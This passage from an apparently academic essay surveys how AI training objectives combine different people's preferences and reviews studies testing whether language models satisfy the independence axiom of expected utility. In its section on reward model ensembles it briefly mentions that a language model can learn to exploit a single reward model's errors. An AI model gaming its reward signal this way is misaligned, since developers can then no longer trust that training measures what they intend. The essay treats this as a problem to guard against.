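Other recent systems use the same products and minimums but apply them to each response separately. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, reward a response by √(U × L), where U scores its value to the user and L its value to the model. U depends on the quality of the answer and on how long it takes to read and produce. L depends on quality, length and whether the model reasoned in the required format. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, this combined score was 7.2% higher than with other training methods on familiar kinds of task and 10.5% higher on new ones. The formula is a Nash product with a zero disagreement point, but the system averages it over responses, so the resulting objective satisfies independence. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when an AI should ask for clarification, explicitly makes the same choice by applying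 its welfare function to realised outcomes. That function includes the sum, the Nash product and maximin as special cases.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. For each answer, they combined the countries' scores by taking the minimum, the average or the maximum. They also tried an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. One of their tasks was to rank the possible answers by popularity:

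| Rule for each answer | Average score | Score of the worst-served country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Taking the minimum did not help the worst-served country, although the differences are small. One likely reason is that the minimum is the score from whichever country dislikes a particular answer most, which may not be the country with the lowest average. A developer who wants to help the group with the lowest average has to track averages, as MaxMin-RLHF does. The adaptive rule is a step in that direction because its weights shift as the countries' past scores change. At any moment, it is still a fixed function of the response and satisfies independence.

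*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) changes the scale of the rewards rather than the rule for combining them. It compares each reward with past rewards from the same preference group, so that a dominant group doesn't set the standard for everyone. If the scales stay fixed, the sum of the rescaled rewards satisfies independence.

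### Ensembles of reward models

Developers sometimes train several reward models on the same task because a language model can learn to exploit the errors of a single one. These models are rival estimates of the same quantity and don't represent people with competing claims. Suppose two of them score three responses:

| Choice | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum for each response, then average | Minimum of the two expected scores |
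|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Even toss between a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Taking the minimum for each response selects c and satisfies independence. Taking the minimum of the expected scores selects the toss and violates it.

Published ensemble methods generally use the first version. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to score a response: the average of the models' scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty λ times the variance between them. Under the average, a and b tie for first at 0.5. With the penalty, they each score 0.5 − 0.25λ, so c wins if λ is above 0.8. All three methods give each response a single number, so independence holds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the lowest-score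 and variance-penalty methods in the same form. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also uses the lowest score for each response, but trains the language model directly on comparisons.

The two versions of the minimum guard against different errors. The toss between a and b is a good hedge if one of the models is right about everything and we don't know which, because its expected score is 0.5 under either model. But each model may be wrong about the response it scores highest, in which case a and b are both worthless and so is the toss. Taking the minimum for each response avoids overestimates as long as at least one model, not necessarily the same one each time, doesn't overrate that response. This is usually the safer version, since training tends to find the responses that a model overrates.

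The second version appears in theoretical work. Zhong and colleagues judge a whole policy by the reward functions that make it look worst, so they also average before taking the worst case. Even with a single party, this can create a preference for mixing that is unrelated to fairness.

### Choosing a principal at random

A system could also train a separate policy for each principal and choose between them at random. The result depends on how often it chooses. Suppose Ann wants a robot to drive to Cardiff, Ben wants it to drive to Amsterdam, and either journey takes three days. If the robot picks a principal once, each has an even chance of success. If it picks again every morning, it reaches Cardiff within three days only if it picks Ann three times in a row, which has a probability of 1/8. The same goes for Ben and Amsterdam, so there is a 3/4 chance that it reaches neither city in that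 time.

A single random draw among policies gives each principal, in expectation, the average of what the separate policies would give them. An average-first agent can reach the points between corners this way, and Kim and colleagues' method sometimes learns such a mixture. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had two objectives, moving in each of two perpendicular directions. With equal weights, the robot walked diagonally. With a rule that rewarded specialising within each run and balance between the two objectives' averages, it committed to one direction in 67% of runs and to the other in 33%.

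If we treat a random draw as a preference, the system violates independence or completeness, as the random ballot does. But the developers may have fixed the chances in advance, in which case the system doesn't rank lotteries.

Developers can also combine policies without drawing one at random, as *MPO* does with policies already trained for different preferences. If all the policies started from the same model and had the same drift penalty, logarithmic pooling gives exactly the same policy as training on the weighted sum of their rewards. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × reward), so pooling adds the weighted rewards in the exponent.

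A "mixture of experts" network, despite its name, divides one computation among sub-networks rather than combining agents. Many large language models contain these sub-networks, called experts. A small router sends each piece of text to a few of them, and the network adds up their outputs to compute its next step. The experts usually train together on one objective, and none has its own reward or a policy it could carry out alone, so this design gives no reason to expect violations of independence. It would resemble a mixture of agents only if developers trained each expert for a different principal and let the router choose one for a whole task.

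### Which systems violate independence

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe training objectives as implicit rules for combining preferences, and list the rules that several kinds of system apply. Whether independence fails depends on both the rule and what it is applied to. The table below leaves out the drift penalty, which favours mixing in any system that uses it.

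| System | Rule | What the rule applies to | Does independence fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to pooled comparisons | Borda count, under ideal conditions | Each response | No |
| Nash learning | Majority margins | Pairs of whole policies | Yes |
| Weighted sum of several rewards | Sum with fixed weights | Either order gives the same result | No |
| Multi-objective learning, rule first | Any function | The returns of each run | No, though the policy may depend on history |
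| Multi-objective learning, average first | Product, minimum or similar | Expected returns | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues' Nash method | Product | Each party's expected reward | Yes |
| MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF | Minimum | Each group's expected reward | Yes |
| GTAlign | Geometric mean | Each response | No |
| Srewa and colleagues' fixed rules | Minimum, average or maximum | Each answer | No |
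| Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule | Weights that favour badly served groups | Each answer | Not at any one moment, but the weights shift |
| Published reward ensembles | Average, minimum or variance penalty | Each response | No |
| Caution about whole policies | Minimum over plausible reward functions | Expected reward | Yes |
| Random choice of principal | Fixed chances | Whole policies | Only if we treat the chances as a preference |
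| Mixture-of-experts network | None, since the experts share one objective | – | Not because of its design |

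## Do current language models satisfy independence?

Outsiders often can't tell how a developer combined people's judgements, but they can ask the finished model to choose between lotteries. When the lotteries are over money, recent models that reason before answering mostly pick the one with the higher expected payout, and so satisfy independence. Researchers know much less about choices between people, where a fair rule and a weighted sum lead to different choices.

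### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They put each question in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

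Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a large positive gap into a probability near 1. The more capable the language model, the better the fitted utilities predicted its choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

Some options were lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. The same trend held when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when they compared the utility of a Democratic victory in 2028 with the utilities of victories by particular candidates. For these lotteries, the correlation between MMLU score and gap was −0.68.

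A small average gap is only weak evidence for independence. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 1 to saving either of two patients and 1.05 to tossing a coin between them. The gap is only 0.05, but no expected utility maximiser would prefer a coin toss between two options it values equally.

A large gap does not prove a violation either. The spacing of the fitted utilities depends on how consistently the model chooses, while the spacing of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities depends on its choices between lotteries. Suppose a model satisfies independence, and three outcomes have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 but fitted utilities of 0, 0.25 and 1. The model is indifferent between the middle outcome and an even toss between the best and the worst, so the toss also has a fitted utility of 0.25. The average fitted utility of the toss's two prizes is 0.5, so there is a gap of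 0.25 even though the model satisfies independence.

### A direct test of the axiom

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested each of the four axioms separately. For independence, they asked a model to choose between two lotteries, then mixed each with the same third lottery and asked again. The score is the share of cases in which the preference stayed the same. Models that reasoned before answering complied more than models that answered at once, both overall and in the breakdown by axiom.

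The prompts for this test included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so the score partly measures how well models follow instructions. In the sample question, the first option is a 67% chance of $30 and the second is a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. Even someone who makes Allais's choices would take the first. Choosing the second is therefore probably a mistake, and a model that avoids it may still violate independence on other questions.

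Gambles without such instructions are more informative. With reasoning turned on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value became higher. It also treated probabilities almost linearly, as independence requires. But the gambles used to find this switch had winning chances between 30% and 70%, so they don't test the probabilities close to certainty that Allais's choices depend on.

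The same model behaved very differently when the prompt told it to act afraid. It almost never gambled. It also gave little weight to even high probabilities, which violates independence. In one transcript it preferred an action that would save one life to one that would save either three or five.

Tak and colleagues also found that most models would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture. This preference may violate the sure-thing principle, but one bet can't show that it does, because a model might expect fewer red balls in the second urn. The tester would also have to find that the model prefers the first urn when betting on black.

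### Newer models and money

Later tests cover more capable models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models took a gamble on at least 94% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value, and on at most 10% of trials where it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, taking the gamble on 83.5% and 10.8% of these trials, respectively.

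In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which counts as risk neutral on a scale of whole tokens. Newer models also changed their answers less when the wording changed. Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends occur because newer models calculate the expected value. In support, they found that older models were closer to risk neutral when asked to reason first.

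Larger sums made the newest models more cautious. With an expected value of $10 million at stake, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 15% of it to avoid the risk, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8%. The models could be maximising expected utility, with each extra dollar mattering less to them than the last. But GPT-5.6 Sol would make the same choices if it valued every dollar equally and treated the 50% chance of the higher prize as 42%, which would violate independence. Since every gamble in the study had even odds, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

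In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments by answering with a single token, without reasoning. The models almost never ranked a plainly worse investment above a better one, and their rankings almost never formed cycles. But adding a third investment that was worse than both could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This violates a condition about irrelevant options, which is different from the independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of each model's attitude to risk can't test the axiom, because they assume a form of expected utility. They also trained a model to have a risk attitude they chose, which shows that training can change the default.

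### One ranking or several?

Other researchers doubt that a single utility function describes these models even without lotteries. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to exchanging them. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarises the answers.

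Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote a sequence of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one, but on average only 59.5% of the sequences met this standard. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6%, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

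The standard is strict, since one small dip fails a sequence, but the failure rate also varied by topic. Models with reasoning met the standard in 89% of sequences about life and species, but in only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in their training data, which would make the inconsistency a result of combining many writers' views.

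Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) examine this idea more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked four kinds of question: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. In nearly every test, the inconsistencies were too large to be independent random noise around one ranking.

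They then fitted a model that draws one of several rankings at random for each question and follows it, with some noise. This model often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did. GPT-OSS 20B behaved as if it had about 3.9 rankings in the car dilemmas, while Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had one there and about 3.1 for jokes.

Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts", and it works much like Newberry and Ord's random ballot. But DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about 4.1 rankings for half-lives, which are a matter of fact, so several rankings may reflect different guesses or shortcuts instead of conflicting values. A model that draws a ranking at random also does not necessarily prefer a lottery to its outcomes, so the finding does not show that the model violates independence.

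### Preferences that don't work as incentives

Even if a model's answers are consistent, they may have little influence on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models over religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%.

They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate Chinese text. In each prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the results without seeing the promises. Work for outcomes the model ranked high won 51.2% of comparisons against work for outcomes it ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance.

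Work produced after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better work. They did worse work when the promised outcome was plainly harmful, so they did not ignore the promises altogether.

Zhou and Ackerman measured effort, whereas independence concerns choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, so the utilities do match some free choices. But a model that satisfies independence in a questionnaire may not pursue the corresponding utility function when carrying out a task.

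### What a finite test can establish

The axioms cover every possible lottery, but a tester can ask only finitely many questions. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that some axioms, such as continuity, cannot be violated by any finite set of answers. Economists have worked out exactly which finite sets of choices an expected utility maximiser could have made. If a model's choices form such a set, further analysis of them cannot reveal a violation of the axioms, but its answers to new questions might.

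In one of these tests, the model has a budget to spend on two kinds of ticket. A rain ticket pays $1 if it rains, and a dry ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose the model buys more rain tickets than dry tickets when rain tickets cost twice as much, and more dry tickets than rain tickets when dry tickets cost twice as much. For an expected utility maximiser who isn't risk-seeking, the first purchase makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. No single set of beliefs can justify both purchases. Andrews had found no published test of this kind on language models by August 2026.

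Andrews proposes using the size of such violations as a penalty in training, which requires no human labels. A model could pass every test and still have terrible goals, so the penalty can only supplement other training. The penalty could also remove a preference for fair lotteries if developers applied it to choices between people, though the version for uncertain prospects would not do this by itself because it covers only amounts of money. Andrews stresses that developers must choose which axioms to enforce, and suggests weaker ones for models that should be cautious about unknown probabilities. Those who want a model to share out chances fairly could start from Epstein and Segal's axioms, but would need a version that works with finite data.

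A simpler test checks whether purchases at different prices could all maximise one utility function. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 came very close to full consistency in 2023, including when it divided money between people. An agent that always chose the division with the highest Nash product would also pass, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 satisfies independence.

Andrews also cites Wen's 2025 finding that assigning models expert roles, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made them substantially less consistent on this test. Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions. An economist and a biotechnology expert may want different things, so a tester who pools their answers is testing a combined agent, which may be inconsistent even if each role is consistent.

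### Noise, framing and imitation

If a test found violations, they would not have to come from combining people's preferences. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that when choices are partly random, we can't test expected utility without some assumption about the randomness.

For example, suppose a model satisfies independence but chooses A over B with probability σ(difference in expected utility), where σ is the logistic function that RLHF uses to turn reward differences into choice probabilities. If the difference is 2, the model picks A 88% of the time. If we replace each option with a mixture that gives the option with 25% probability and the same C otherwise, the difference falls to 0.5 and the model picks the A mixture 62% of the time. A tester who asks each question once will see the two answers disagree in 41% of cases. Switches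 from A to the B mixture will be more than four times as common as switches from B to the A mixture, so the noise will look like a systematic violation.

Asking many times helps, because this kind of noise can't push the share of answers choosing the preferred option below 50%. But that share can fall below 50% if the model draws on several rankings. Suppose that 60% of the time the model follows a ranking that favours A by 2, and the rest of the time it follows one that favours B by 8. It then picks A over B 53% of the time, but picks the mixture containing A over the one containing B only 42% of the time, even though each ranking satisfies independence.

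Models may also imitate people, who often make Allais's choices. The Qwen model prompted to act frightened shows how easily a prompt can produce such choices. Imitation may also explain why GPT-4o discounts future money hyperbolically, as Mazeika and colleagues found. A group whose members differ in patience discounts in much the same way, but so do individual people, so GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from text.

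*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's argument that Allais's choices need not violate independence, because they may come from someone who can't rank the two options, like the coalitions that give up completeness.

### Choices between people

Results about money may not carry over to decisions that affect other people. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at 9.1 tokens when it played for itself and at 8.0 when it played for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same way in both cases. But each gamble had only one beneficiary, so no model had to weigh one person's chances against another's.

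In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), the older models all threw away a single low-value item instead of giving it to one person and making the others envious. An agent that maximised total welfare would not do this. An agent that cares about equal results might, and such an agent could still satisfy independence.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could leave the choice between two patients to a coin flip, but they did so much less often than people did. A model that chose the flip might only be indifferent between the patients or reluctant to judge. A tester could check this by making both outright choices slightly better for everyone and seeing whether the model still chooses the flip.

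### A test that would tell

A better test would put Diamond's two claimants in the position of Alice and Bob. An assistant has one spare ticket and must decide in advance whether Ann or Ben gets it. Both already have 2 points of benefit, and the ticket would bring Ann to 5 or Ben to 6. But with probability p, the organisers will withdraw the ticket and give Ben an unrelated prize, bringing him to 10 points and leaving Ann with 2.

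| Chance of Ben's prize | Sum if the model names Ann | Sum if it names Ben | Product if it names Ann | Product if it names Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 25% | 8.25 | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 10 | 21 | 16 |

An agent that maximises the sum of expected benefits names Ben at every p below 1. An agent that maximises the product switches to Ann once p passes 1/12, or about 8%. An agent that maximises Epstein and Segal's score, m² − Kv, switches at 26% if K is 1/2 and never switches if K is below about 0.21. A model that always names Ben may therefore still give a little weight to equal chances.

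The prize has to replace the ticket, because if Ben could receive both, an agent that multiplied the benefits in each outcome and then averaged the products might also switch to Ann without violating independence.

The most important control is to offer the prize to Ann instead. The product rule then favours Ben at every p. Random noise, or a random draw among several rankings, would have the same effect whoever might win the prize, because mixing shrinks the difference between the two options equally in both cases. So if a model switches to Ann only when the prize might go to Ben, it is probably responding to how the chances are shared. The tester should also offer a single user the same totals of 7, 8 and 12 points. A reversal there would suggest an unusual attitude to risk rather than fairness between people.

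Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to run the test both in a questionnaire and in a real task, such as dividing computing time between two users. To check whether a violation comes from the way developers combined preferences, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same two groups' feedback, one with a weighted sum and the other with the Nash product of expected rewards. If only the second copy switches to Ann, the combination rule caused the switch.

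The tester can then tell the model that Ben didn't win the prize and let it choose again. If it switches back to Ben, it has the same weakness as the couple who paid the broker twice.
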